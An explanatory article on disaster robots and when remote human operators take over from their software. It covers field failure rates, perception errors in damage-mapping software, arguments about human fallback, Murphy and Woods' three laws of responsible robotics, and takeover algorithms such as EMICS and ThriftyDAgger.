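# Remote human takeover of disaster robots

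## Disaster robots and how people control them from a distance

Disaster robots are mobile machines that work at fires, collapsed buildings, floods, mine accidents and nuclear or chemical emergencies, where the site is too dangerous or cramped for a person. Ground robots move on tracks or legs. They carry cameras into rubble and measure gas or radiation, and the largest drag hoses and spray water. Aerial robots, or drones, survey damage and look for people from above. Marine robots, including small boats and submersibles, inspect bridges and help reopen ports after earthquakes. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics* describes how, after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, underwater vehicles recovered bodies from flooded areas, while ground robots and drones entered parts of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant that were dangerous for people.

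The first known use of robots for search and rescue was in September 2001, at the World Trade Center in New York. In *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a non-profit group that brings robots and expert operators to disaster sites, counted 49 more disasters in 17 countries where responders had used robots.

Some fire services now have standing robot teams. In June 2026, a cold-storage warehouse burned in the Boyle Heights district of Los Angeles. Commanders ordered crews out of the building after flames reached an ammonia line, according to FireRescue1's *LAFD crews battle warehouse fire involving solar panels, ammonia leak* (2026). Days later, the authorities sent a firefighting robot and heavy-lift helicopters to fight flare-ups, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Heavy-lift helicopters, firefighting robot aid battle at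 cold storage facility* (2026). In Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), Richard Diede explains that the city fire department values the robots most for removing crews from conditions they might not survive while the firefighting continues.

The New York City Fire Department uses its robots mainly for observation. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) describes a leak in a 24-inch steam main near Grand Central Station, where heat and pressure kept people back. The department sent drones and Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Spot's thermal and environmental readings helped responders find the exact source, so repair crews could order the right parts. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to try portable mesh radio networks and Cerberus, a version of Spot with a manipulator arm.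 Responders move Cerberus into a hazardous area remotely and watch through its cameras, according to *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The State Emergency Service runs a robotics team in Kyiv that responds to Russian missile and drone strikes. One of its machines lifts wrecked vehicles, which can block the way to a damaged building. Inna Kovtun, who leads the team, trained in Austria and Germany to operate the robots. She says in UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* that robots are "a support tool" and will never be able to replace people.

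### Four ways to divide the control

Almost every disaster robot is connected to a human operator by cable or radio. How much the operator does and how much the robot's software does varies widely. Suppose a night watchman is missing in a smoke-filled warehouse, and the fire crew has one tracked robot with a video camera, a thermal camera and a sensor that measures distance to obstacles.

Under direct teleoperation, the operator commands every movement, and the tracks stop when the operator lets go of the joystick. The operator steers down each aisle using the thermal picture, judges whether the gap between two racks is wide enough, and decides whether a warm patch on the floor is a person or a motor. Los Angeles has worked this way since it put the RS3, a tracked firefighting vehicle, into service. LAFD (2020), the city fire department's announcement, describes a vehicle with a water flow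 of 2,500 gallons a minute and a hand controller with high-definition video. According to Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*, the operator can stand 900 feet away and watch four cameras, including one on the nozzle and a thermal imager for finding victims.

Under shared control, the operator's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine how it moves. In the warehouse, the operator points the robot down the aisle, while the software slows it near a rack, steers it around a fallen pallet and blocks a command that would send it off the loading dock. Legged robots need some shared control just to walk, because no operator could place four feet by joystick. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who has worked at disaster sites since 2001, compares the arrangement to riding a horse. The rider gives a direction and trusts the horse to lift its legs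 and notice things on its own, she told Demaitre (2021) in *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*.

In supervisory control, the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it, sets goals and steps in when needed. For example, the operator draws a box around twelve aisles on a map, and the software plans a route and drives the robot along it. The operator watches the thermal picture and the map as it fills in. If the robot halts at a half-closed fire door, the operator tells it to try the next one.

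A fully autonomous robot works without anyone watching. The incident commander gives it a task, and it searches the building alone and returns with a map and a list of places where its software detected a person. The list leaves out anything the programmers did not design the software to recognise. Parts of such a system have been built. A student team made a small wheeled robot that enters a room, scans the walls for heat, aims a nozzle and sprays the hot spot. It won a 2020 robotics competition, but nobody had tried it in a real fire when Scientific American described it.

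The four modes are ways of dividing work between a person and a computer, and they don't rank robots from worse to better. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, warned against such a ranking in 2012. Murphy, its co-chair, summarises the advice in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, a briefing on military and humanitarian robots. The task force recommended abandoning the effort to define levels of autonomy and asking instead which functions go to the person and which to the computer. One robot can pass through several modes in a single mission. The prototype in *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), built for dismantling illegal drug laboratories, explored and mapped a mock-up laboratory by itself, but a person took the controls to put dangerous objects into a safe container. On runs where the operators did the driving,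 they still used the robot's map to spot rooms they had missed and let it find its own way back to the start.

### The World Trade Center and the taskable agent

Before 2001, most researchers expected rescue robots to eventually become fully autonomous. The World Trade Center response changed many of their minds. Murphy, who led one of the four scientific teams there, is the main source on how that happened.

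The World Trade Center towers collapsed into dense steel rubble. Most openings were less than a metre wide and still radiating heat. Fire interfered with the scent that search dogs follow. Cameras on poles could see only about two metres in, and some melted. Shoebox-sized robots, designed to inspect ducts and pipes, routinely went 5 to 20 metres. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that between 11 and 21 September 2001, responders called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those occasions, to search eight voids. The robots spent an average of under seven minutes in each void. They found no survivors, but they found several sets of remains and helped crews look for quicker routes down to the basement.

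People drove every one of these robots manually. Murphy attributes this to the unexpected complexity of the rubble, the limits of the sensors, and rescuers' distrust of full autonomy. In 2004, she judged autonomous control unrealistic at that time and undesirable for the near term.

By 2016 Murphy had turned this into a more general claim. Researchers before the attack, she wrote in the CRASAR essay, had assumed that every robot should be a taskable agent, which carries out an assigned task on its own and returns. They saw remote human control as a stopgap until somebody wrote the software. But the responders wanted remote presence, which means using a robot to see and act at the scene from a distance in real time. Disasters always bring surprises, time is short, and a rescuer who glimpses something odd wants to turn the camera at once. Murphy found this preference in almost every response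 task, with drones and marine robots as well as ground robots.

Murphy often uses "remote presence" and "teleoperation" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. Teleoperation describes who moves the robot, while remote presence describes what the robot is for. If software could drive perfectly through rubble, nobody would need a joystick, but a structural engineer would still want to look through the camera and ask the robot to go back a bit. A taskable agent returns with its findings too late for the engineer to redirect it.

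The 2001 evidence supports the claim only in part, because responders at the World Trade Center never had a choice between an autonomous robot and a teleoperated one. The models they used on the pile had no interface for computer control. A larger robot, the Packbot, carried a computer, but no autonomy software was available for it. The deployment therefore showed that teleoperation was useful and that autonomy was not ready, but it could not show which one rescuers would prefer if both worked.

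The collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment block in Surfside, Florida, in 2021 is a better test because by then drones could fly some missions alone. Squads from several agencies made about 600 flights. In her briefing, Murphy sorts the flights into four purposes, and only mapping the site used autonomous flight. Live views for the searchers, close inspection of the structure and pictures for the public all relied on remote presence. The squads picked their own drones, and chose a model that was reliable, easy to carry and good for many jobs over the one with the most advanced obstacle avoidance. This choice by working crews is evidence about batteries and convenience as much as about autonomy.

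People watching a robot's video live can miss what it shows. At the World Trade Center, one robot filmed three sets of remains in a hollow steel beam. Several task force members watched the video repeatedly but identified only one set. Firefighters in Florida later noticed the other two on the tape.

### What "human fallback" can mean

The fallback operator is the person who takes over or gives instructions when a robot cannot continue safely. "Human fallback" covers four different acts, which require very different things of the operator.

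Stopping the robot is the simplest form of takeover. The operator sees flames ahead in the warehouse and presses a button. They need to know little about the situation beyond sensing that something is wrong. But a stop helps only if the robot ends up in a safe state, meaning a condition that it can reach by itself and that carries an acceptably low risk. A tracked robot on a clear concrete floor is in a safe state as soon as it halts. A drone has to hover on a draining battery or find somewhere to land, and a robot that stops beside a burning rack may catch fire.

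Sometimes the robot's software halts and sends the operator a query, such as whether a doorway is passable or whether a shape is a person. The operator answers and the robot drives on. The operator may need only a still picture and a minute's thought to decide.

To correct the plan, the operator changes the robot's goal or route, often without a prompt from the robot, while the software continues to drive. For example, the operator might tell the robot to skip an aisle where the roof is sagging, or to go back to a heat source and look from the other side. In *Rescue bots*, Murphy gave Donaldson the example of a snake-shaped robot that finds its own way into a debris pile, while its operator might ask it to back up or provide a better view.

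Driving the robot by hand is the only one of the four in which the person takes over its motion. The operator needs working controls, live video with little delay and enough practice to use them. The operator also needs situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the robot, what that means and what will happen next. The operator may have to build this understanding from nothing in a few seconds.

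So an assurance that a human can always step in means little unless readers know whether the human would be answering the robot's queries or steering it. An office worker with a map could answer the warehouse robot's query about the doorway, but probably couldn't steer the robot out from under a leaning rack.

### Who is driving now

Most of the ground robots that fire and rescue services send to real emergencies still have a person driving them throughout. The RS3 in Los Angeles is one example. New York's Spot was also under remote control when it surveyed a collapsed parking garage in 2023, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Robot Dog Surveys Collapsed New York Parking Garage*. So was Cerberus in its El Paso trial, although Homeland Security presented the trial as part of a programme on autonomous systems. Software in these four-legged machines handles the footing, but a person chooses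 where they go. In slides on robots at disasters, Murphy (2019) noted that all of them were teleoperated and that operators turn off the autonomy they have.

Autonomy in disaster robots has so far appeared mostly in drones. A mapping drone flies a planned pattern over a site and takes overlapping pictures. Software does this well because the sky is mostly empty and nobody needs the result immediately. Launching has also become faster. Sterling Heights, Michigan, can send drones from three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Even these drones still provide remote presence, letting firefighters see the scene before they commit equipment.

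On the ground, software that explores and navigates by itself is still largely limited to prototypes and exercises. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* describes one example. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (2019) describes another, CENTAURO, a European research robot that combined autonomous functions with a telepresence suit worn by the operator. The services that would buy such systems are wary. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reports that responders in a field exercise with KHG, Germany's nuclear emergency service, cared first about robots that run reliably around the clock and were very cautious about AI and autonomous functions that nobody had systematically evaluated. Their emphasis on reliability is understandable because robots often break down in the field.

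A person can take over a robot only if software was controlling it. The RS3's operator drives it from the moment it leaves its trailer, so if the operator loses the picture, nothing else is steering the robot. Takeover becomes relevant when software is flying a mapping drone through its pattern, driving a ground robot back to the entrance, or moving a prototype through a building. It also comes up in small ways under shared control, whenever the software brakes for an obstacle that the operator can see is only smoke.

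## How disaster robots fail and why a person must be able to take over

Disaster robots fail often. Tracks come off, batteries run down and computers crash. Even when the hardware works, the software can mistake a shadow for damage, or the operator can stop the robot by pressing the wrong button. A remote person can fix only some of these problems, so the case for a human fallback depends partly on which failures are most common.

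### Breakdowns in the field

The main failure counts for ground robots come from the University of South Florida in the early 2000s. For *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) collected failure records from 13 robots of seven models over two years and applied two standard measures from manufacturing. Mean time between failures, which is hours run divided by number of failures, was 8 hours. Availability, which is the share of time a robot is fit to use rather than broken or under repair, was below 50%.

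*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the records to 15 robots and three years. The mean time between failures rose to 24 hours and availability to 54%. If both figures measure time the same way, each failure put a robot out of action for about 20 hours on average, since 24 hours of running in every 44 is roughly 54%. A crew that wanted one working robot would have done well to bring two, though if the two broke down independently, both would still have been out of action about a fifth of the time.

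Running times and repair times varied widely, and Carlson and colleagues warned that these averages do not reliably predict future failures. If failures did occur at a steady rate, a robot that averaged 24 hours between them would have about an 8% chance of failing during a two-hour search, and one that averaged 8 hours would have about a 22% chance.

Roboticists often quote a range of 6 to 20 hours between failures. The range comes from *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), which combined ten studies of 15 robot models used in urban search and rescue or by the military. One study covered the World Trade Center response, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. In one study, testers recorded 35 failures in 32 days. The range is wide partly because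 researchers disagree about what counts as a failure, as *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) points out. For example, some might count a robot that jams and comes free after a minute of wiggling, while others might not.

Carlson's thesis classified 44 failures from 13 studies, first by whether the cause was physical or human. Physical failures occur in parts of the robot such as the sensors, power supply, control system or effectors, which are the parts that move it or act on things. Human failures include design errors and errors made while using the robot. Carlson divided the errors in use into slips, where the operator means to do the right thing but does something else, and mistakes, where the operator correctly carries out a wrong plan, and found that slips were more common. The classification also records whether a crew could repair the failure in the field,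 and whether it ended the mission, which made it a terminal failure, or only delayed or degraded it.

Effectors and control systems caused the most physical failures, but their shares varied a lot between studies. Effectors accounted for 50% of failures in one study, and the control system accounted for 54% in another. Carlson and Murphy also found platforms built for a narrow set of conditions, radios with too little range, and links with too little capacity for video. In two of the studies, two-thirds of the failures could be repaired in the field. In a different study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone finished the repair.

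These figures are more than twenty years old, and newer ones come mostly from other kinds of field robot. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed reports from 445 dives by Sentry, an uncrewed submersible that surveys the deep sea for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. They used language models to sort the reports and settled by hand any that the models sorted differently. Something departed from the plan on 43.1% of the dives, but only 5.4% ended in an abort. Over about 5,400 hours of deployment, that averages one dive that departed from the plan every 28 hours and one aborted dive every 225 hours.

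The 28 hours is close to the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues found in 2004, although Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the plan and counted dives instead of single faults. The number of troubled dives that still met their goals is more encouraging. These dives often succeeded because the onboard software or the operators dealt with the fault. However, Sentry is one machine with a specialist crew, and a fire service that uses its robot a few times a year may not do as well.

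Two recent trials on land measured how often people had to step in. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a team of robots rehearsed a lunar mission, and operators had to take unplanned manual control for 8.45% of the mission time. The team's Spot robot stood idle for 31.8% of the mission because of technical problems at the start. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robots walked by themselves for about 90% of the mission time. The safety operator's interventions were short but clustered in the difficult parts of the forest, so an operator may have nothing to do for half an hour and then have to step in several times within a few minutes.

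### Errors of perception

A robot in perfect working order can still report something false. Breakdown statistics miss such errors because nothing stops.

During CURSE'26, a large drone exercise in May 2026, a program called CLARKE appeared to greatly overstate road damage. Teams in Florida and Missouri photographed sites in their own areas, stitched the pictures into maps and sent them to a central office, where CLARKE labelled the damage to buildings and roads. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, checked its output on nine maps with about 50 kilometres of road. CLARKE labelled 35.3% of the road length (about 18 kilometres) as damaged, while inspection by eye suggested about 5% (2.5 kilometres). On one map it marked nearly 80% of the road length as totally damaged.

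The program reported false damage even though no part of the system had broken. It takes each road's position from a public map, and where the map and the photograph did not line up, it classified the ground beside the road. Shadows, dark tar and overhanging trees caused more false reports of damage. An emergency manager who trusted the result could have sent ambulances on long detours around open roads.

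CLARKE did better on buildings, with a micro F1 score of 0.834. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of labels that are correct. But only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that called every building undamaged would have scored about 0.90. The exercise therefore tested for false alarms and could hardly show whether CLARKE finds real damage. Manzini and colleagues call exercises like this a weak test of the model. They consider human oversight critical and think the person checking the output needs to be skilled in machine learning.

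During Hurricane Helene in 2024, a drone team at Dekle Beach, Florida, had a poor wireless connection and sent its map at reduced resolution. The developers of CLARKE, the program that labeled the buildings on the map, judged the labels invalid and withheld them. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, later ran the program on the full-resolution map, and the labels changed for 82.6% of the buildings. Correcting the position of the building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages measure how unstable the labels were but not how accurate they were, because the comparison does not establish which label was right for each building.

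Some teams plan for perception errors from the start. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that competed in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search tunnels and caves for hidden objects. In unfamiliar surroundings, the detection software found enough objects only if the engineers accepted many false alarms, so the operator checked every detection before reporting it. In the final, teams could submit only 45 reports for 40 objects, so a team that submitted more than five false alarms could no longer report every object.

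Errors in perception and reasoning cause a minority of failures when AI runs a robot, at least on benchmark tasks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) sorts 4,772 failures by cause. These cognitive errors accounted for 28% to 38% of failures in the three test suites where they were most frequent, and less than 8% in ten others. In one suite the most common problem was that the robot lost its hold on an object, which might still happen after a remote person who understands the scene better than the software takes over.

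### What a remote person can repair

A remote operator can usually correct a robot's failure of judgement, perception or planning if the robot can still move and send back a picture. The operator can see that a black patch on the road is a shadow, reject a false detection or choose another staircase. Operators can usually fix wrong settings too. During the 2018 Kilauea eruption, a drone would only hover until its pilot changed an altitude limit left over from an earlier flight.

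A remote operator cannot mend a broken track or recharge a dead battery. Someone has to reach the robot with tools, or the crew has to get it out. Carlson classed two-thirds of failures as repairable in the field, but those repairs had to be done by hand. If the robot is on the far side of a fire, where the crew can't reach it, a loose track can end its mission just as a burnt-out motor would.

For many physical failures, a remote operator can't fix the fault but can limit its effects. An operator can't charge a battery from outside the building but can call the robot back while it still has enough power to return. If one camera fails, the operator may be able to steer with another. Sentry's crew could compensate for a weak thruster by changing the control software. If the radio fails, though, the operator can do nothing, and the robot must rely on its own programming.

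### Arguments for keeping a person within reach

The most common argument for letting a person take over is that disasters present situations nobody modelled. Robots met several at the World Trade Center. Most of the voids were full of paper, and the robots sank into it. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run, according to Murphy. In a damaged building nearby, sprinkler water had turned the dust on the stairs to mud, and a Packbot couldn't climb to the top.

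The team at a German chemical plant had to improvise even more. Two weeks after a fire in November 2024, a damaged reactor turned out to contain an explosive gas that a shock could set off. Someone had to open a valve beside the reactor to let in an inert gas, but nobody could safely go within about 200 metres. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, describe how their team opened the valve with a tracked robot. In a rehearsal, the robot could reach a similar valve only by raising itself on its flippers, which risked tipping it over. So the plant's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the tip that would pull the valve's lever even if the operators' aim was slightly off. During the mission, a member of the plant's crisis team watched the robot's video, recognised the reactor among the burnt equipment and helped the operators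 pick the right valve.

It is hard to imagine software that could have done all this alone, so the mission is good evidence for having people who can improvise. It is weaker evidence about whether a person could take over successfully from software halfway through a task, because the operators drove the robot by hand throughout, and the most inventive step, the rope loop, came before it set off.

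Robinson and colleagues tested that question more directly in 16 search missions lasting ten hours in total, with robots looking for ropes, drills and mannequins that stood in for survivors. An operator could direct the robots on some missions, and the rest ran without human help. The teams with an operator found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events. The operators left the driving to the software most of the time, but stepped in to send robots towards promising areas and to guide them through places where they tended to go wrong. In routine conditions, the teams with and without an operator scored about the same. This fits the argument for human takeover, since a person should help most when conditions are not routine, although ten hours with one group's robots is a small sample.

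Another argument for human takeover is that a robot may not do everything the worker it replaces would do. A firefighter in a warehouse carries a hose, but also feels the floor give, hears someone knocking and kicks boxes out of the way. If a robot goes in alone and fails, nobody is there to do these things. Ethicists who write about rescue robots have raised a similar concern about victims, because working through a robot can make it harder for medical staff to judge who needs treatment first. A remote operator can make up for part of this loss by looking, listening and deciding what to do, but cannot physically clear the way themselves.

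This argument applies only where a person would otherwise have gone in. Nobody could have crawled into the burning voids at the World Trade Center, so the robots there did not replace anyone. When such a robot fails, rescuers lose a view they would not have had without it. A robot that replaces a firefighter on a hose line leaves a bigger gap when it fails, so the fire service needs a stronger fallback for it.

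A stalled robot can also do harm by blocking a narrow staircase that people need to get out, or by leaving a trapped person alone again just after finding them. This risk is plausible, but none of the failure counts above measures how often it happens. It is also a reason to have other ways of recovering the robot besides remote control. An operator can back the robot down the stairs if its computer has merely halted in front of an obstacle, but the crew needs a rope if a track has broken. At the World Trade Center, one robot went in on a safety rope even though it had a wireless link.

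A robot's speaker may matter more to a trapped person than its ability to move. The shoebox-sized robots at the World Trade Center had two-way audio, so an operator could have talked to a survivor even if the robot was stuck. Ethicists have pointed out that someone injured and alone under rubble may be frightened when a robot arrives. Hearing a human voice would probably help, and that requires a person on the link.

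The last argument is that somebody must be responsible for choices such as whom to search for first, and software can make such a choice without anyone noticing. Ethicists have used the example of a drone that searches for victims and delivers medicine from a base in the middle of a city. The engineer who wrote its route planner may have thought only about distance and made it start with the nearest streets. If many students live near the base, the drone will find plenty of people quickly, but most of them will be young and fairly likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait longer.

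A fallback operator would not solve this problem, because the drone never gets stuck or sends a request for help, so no one has a reason to step in. Someone has to be responsible for the drone's priorities, setting them before the flight and changing them during it if needed. This is usually the incident commander's job.

Relying on a person to take over also carries a risk. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) discusses "moral crumple zones", arrangements in which human operators take the blame for accidents that they did not fully control. A person who had three seconds to take over from failing software can easily be blamed, even if they could not have prevented the accident.

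### The three laws of responsible robotics

In 2009, Murphy and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, proposed three laws of responsible robotics as an alternative to those in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under Asimov's laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Murphy and Woods objected that these laws make the robot responsible for safety. Real robots cannot reliably recognise people or understand a scene, and a robot is legally a product, so responsibility falls on the people who make and use it.

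Their first law therefore applies to humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This calls for safety plans, checklists and recorders like an aircraft's black box. Murphy and Woods also rejected the excuse that an accident was unpredictable, because designers can be sure that some disturbance will occur even if they don't know which one.

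The second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. A fire commander, a victim and a hacker should not all have the same power over it. This matters for takeover because many people at a disaster site might want to give the robot orders.

The third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this protection allows a smooth transfer of control and respects the other two laws. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to have something like reflexes, so that they could avoid a collision without waiting for a remote operator, who sees the scene late and through a narrow view and may be tired or distracted. Shared control that blocks dangerous moves dates from the 1960s, but many expensive robots still lacked it in 2009. Murphy and Woods suspected that buyers underestimated how often things go wrong and so did not want to pay for the extra sensors.

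Murphy and Woods used "smooth transfer" to mean that people and robots should be able to change who controls what without disruption, whether in an emergency or because someone sees trouble coming. Designers should work out in advance when a transfer is needed and how it will happen. Research on aircraft and other automated systems had already linked abrupt transfers to accidents. Murphy and Woods also found it ironic that the more a robot can do alone, the better it must be at working with people, because there are more moments when control may have to change hands.

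They thought designers may be right to withhold the human override when events move too fast for people to react. Their example was an aircraft pilot, who may be unable to override some of the software commands that keep the plane within safe limits. The same reasoning would let a drone avoid a power line even if its pilot, watching delayed video, was steering towards it.

A robot's protection is only as good as its perception. Murphy and Woods would give the robot authority where it is faster or better informed than the person, but at CURSE'26 CLARKE was much faster than any person and still wrong about miles of road. Withholding the override makes most sense for simple reflexes with well-tested sensors, such as stopping at an edge, and much less for judgements about what an object is or whether a route is safe. Murphy and Woods did not put a number on how quick or smooth a transfer has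 to be, so designers still have to turn the aim of their third law into a test.

### The case against relying on a human fallback

Human operators cause many failures. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, attributes more than half of the failures in robot deployments to human error. The figure comes from her book on robots at 34 disasters between 2001 and 2013. In an interview for Emergency Management's *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy said that the records included 13 terminal failures and that about 51% of cases involved human error. With so few failures, one or two more cases either way would change the percentage noticeably. Murphy, Manzini and Peres later traced four failed drone missions at Hurricane Ian to human error.

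The figure does not show that software would have done better, because people were driving most of these robots and so had most of the opportunities to make an error. A fair comparison would need the failure rate of autonomous robots on the same missions, and nobody had sent autonomous ground robots into the same rubble. Murphy also blames many of the errors on the designers, who in her view often gave operators an interface that did not show the information needed for a better decision. A fallback operator with the same interface would probably fail in the same way.

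Adding a person can also slow a team down. In Robinson and colleagues' missions, teams with an operator found their first object sooner but took longer to respond to information from the robots. Operators also reported that they couldn't always understand what the robots were doing, even after missions that went well.

A more serious objection is that an untested human fallback can become an excuse for deploying a robot that isn't ready. A manufacturer can describe its software as supervised, and the buyer can tell the public that a human is always in charge, when neither has checked whether that human could notice an error in time. CLARKE's road labels could have been deployed this way, with one data manager expected to find and correct 15 kilometres of falsely reported damage during a hurricane. Manzini and colleagues instead declared the road component not ready for operational use.

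Murphy has argued just as strongly against waiting for better robots. CRASAR's *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015) describes how marine robots helped to reopen a Japanese fishing port after the 2011 tsunami by inspecting it in four hours. Divers would have needed two weeks, after a wait of more than six months, and the local fishing cooperatives would have missed the salmon season. The essay also argues that disaster robots will not improve until professionals own and use them.

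A human fallback makes this argument easier to accept, because a fire service can use an imperfect robot while a person covers for its weaknesses. But the person can help only with problems that can be fixed remotely. Before relying on a fallback operator, the service needs to test the robot and operator together, with some of the failures the robot is likely to have. Murphy notes that even when drones map a site automatically, a human supervises the flight and is on call for problems.

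## When control should pass to a person and who decides

An on-call operator can help only if something prompts them to step in, either an alarm from the robot's software or the judgement of someone watching the screen. If the prompt comes too late, the operator takes over a robot that is already stuck, for example under a rack. Prompting too often makes the operator spend the mission on problems the software would have solved alone.

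### What can trigger a takeover

A failed self-check is the simplest trigger. The software compares a reading with a limit and alerts the operator when the reading is outside it. A robot searching a smoke-filled warehouse might check its battery charge, its motor temperature, whether its thermal camera is still sending pictures and whether its route planner can find a path to the next aisle. Self-checks are easy to run and explain, but engineers have to think of each one in advance, and a robot can pass them all and still drive down the wrong aisle.

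Lack of progress can reveal problems that nobody listed in advance. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, used it in a program called EMICS, which switches a robot between manual driving and autonomous navigation. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected is in the way. EMICS subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, then smooths it so that a brief pause does not count:

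new smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

In the original version, a smoothed error above 0.07 metres per second triggered a switch. Chiou and colleagues chose both numbers by replaying earlier trials and looking for values that best matched when human operators had switched. If the robot stopped completely, the error would be 0.1 metres per second, the largest possible, and the smoothed error would cross the threshold at the 20th reading.

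This version switched far too often in a pilot test. Its replacement grades the error as small, medium or large, and switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. A reversing robot makes no progress towards its goal, but someone is probably backing it out of a tight spot.

An unfamiliar scene can also be a reason to hand control to a person. Software that learned from examples is least reliable in situations unlike them, so a robot trained in dry corridors may do badly in one full of foam. A high estimated chance of failure is a reason to call a person even in a familiar scene, because some familiar tasks leave little room for error.

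Finally, a person watching the robot can decide to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into trouble, and the participant could step in once, by marking a point on the map for it to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in earlier, on average, than the 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and the five experienced users. Novices reacted to obvious cues such as a stall or a nearby wall, while people who knew more about robots gave the robot time to free itself.

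Waiting avoids needless takeovers if the robot frees itself, but it would be dangerous near an edge. The finding is tentative because it comes from only five experienced users, and the statistics appear to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Participants also knew that their job was to look for trouble, so the experiment shows when people act on a problem they expect, but gives little evidence of whether they would notice one after an uneventful hour.

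### ThriftyDAgger, a worked example

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that calls a person to take over a robot when the situation is unfamiliar or the algorithm estimates that the robot is likely to fail. The robot is trained by imitation. A person demonstrates a task, and the software learns a policy, which is a rule that picks the robot's next action from its current situation. The robot then practises, and the person takes over when called. The same rules can decide when to call someone after training.

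To measure novelty, ThriftyDAgger trains several copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations. In a familiar situation, the copies choose nearly the same action, for example steering 9, 10 and 11 degrees left. In an unfamiliar one, they may choose 30 degrees left, 5 right and 20 right, because no demonstration covered anything similar. The algorithm calculates how much each part of the action varies across the copies and averages the results.

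To measure risk, it learns from experience how likely the policy is to reach the goal from a given situation, and subtracts this estimate from 1. The estimate gives less weight to successes many steps away, so the result is a score, not a true probability. The score is also unreliable in situations unlike the training data, which is why high novelty triggers a call regardless of its value.

The algorithm gives control to a person when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It returns control to the robot only when the person's actions closely match what the robot's policy would have done and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

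The user sets a budget for how often the robot may call a person, such as 1% of time steps. ThriftyDAgger then sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each at the level that 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. Either can trigger a call, so the total can approach 2%. In one test, novelty triggered calls at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Calls can also exceed the budget when the robot enters a worse place than any it has been in before, because it will exceed the thresholds more often.

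Hoque and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a human supervisor had decided when to step in during training. When it could also call for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 of 20 using the novelty measure alone and 12 of 20 using the risk measure alone.

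In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. When the same people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed 5.1, even though there was no card game to distract them. Relying on constant watching to decide when to take over works poorly when one person has several robots, although threading rings, the task in this test, is very different from searching a burning building.

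ThriftyDAgger's risk score estimates only how likely the robot is to fail its task. If a robot ran over a casualty's hand on its way to the far aisle, ThriftyDAgger would still count the run as a success because the robot reached its goal. A fire service would need a separate estimate of physical harm, with its own, probably much lower, threshold for handing control to a person.

### When a call is worth the cost

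Calling a person has a cost, because the robot waits and the operator has to drop something else. A simple rule is that the software should ask for help when

chance of failure × loss that help would avoid > cost of asking

Suppose a stuck robot delays the crew by 40 minutes and calling the operator takes two. If the operator can always prevent the failure, the software should call whenever the chance of getting stuck is above 5%. If the operator can prevent it only half the time, a call saves an average of 20 minutes when the robot would otherwise get stuck, and the threshold rises to 10%. When a trapped person is waiting for the robot, getting stuck does far more harm, so the software should call at a much smaller chance of failure. ThriftyDAgger instead bases its thresholds on how often the operator is willing to be called, regardless of what is at stake.

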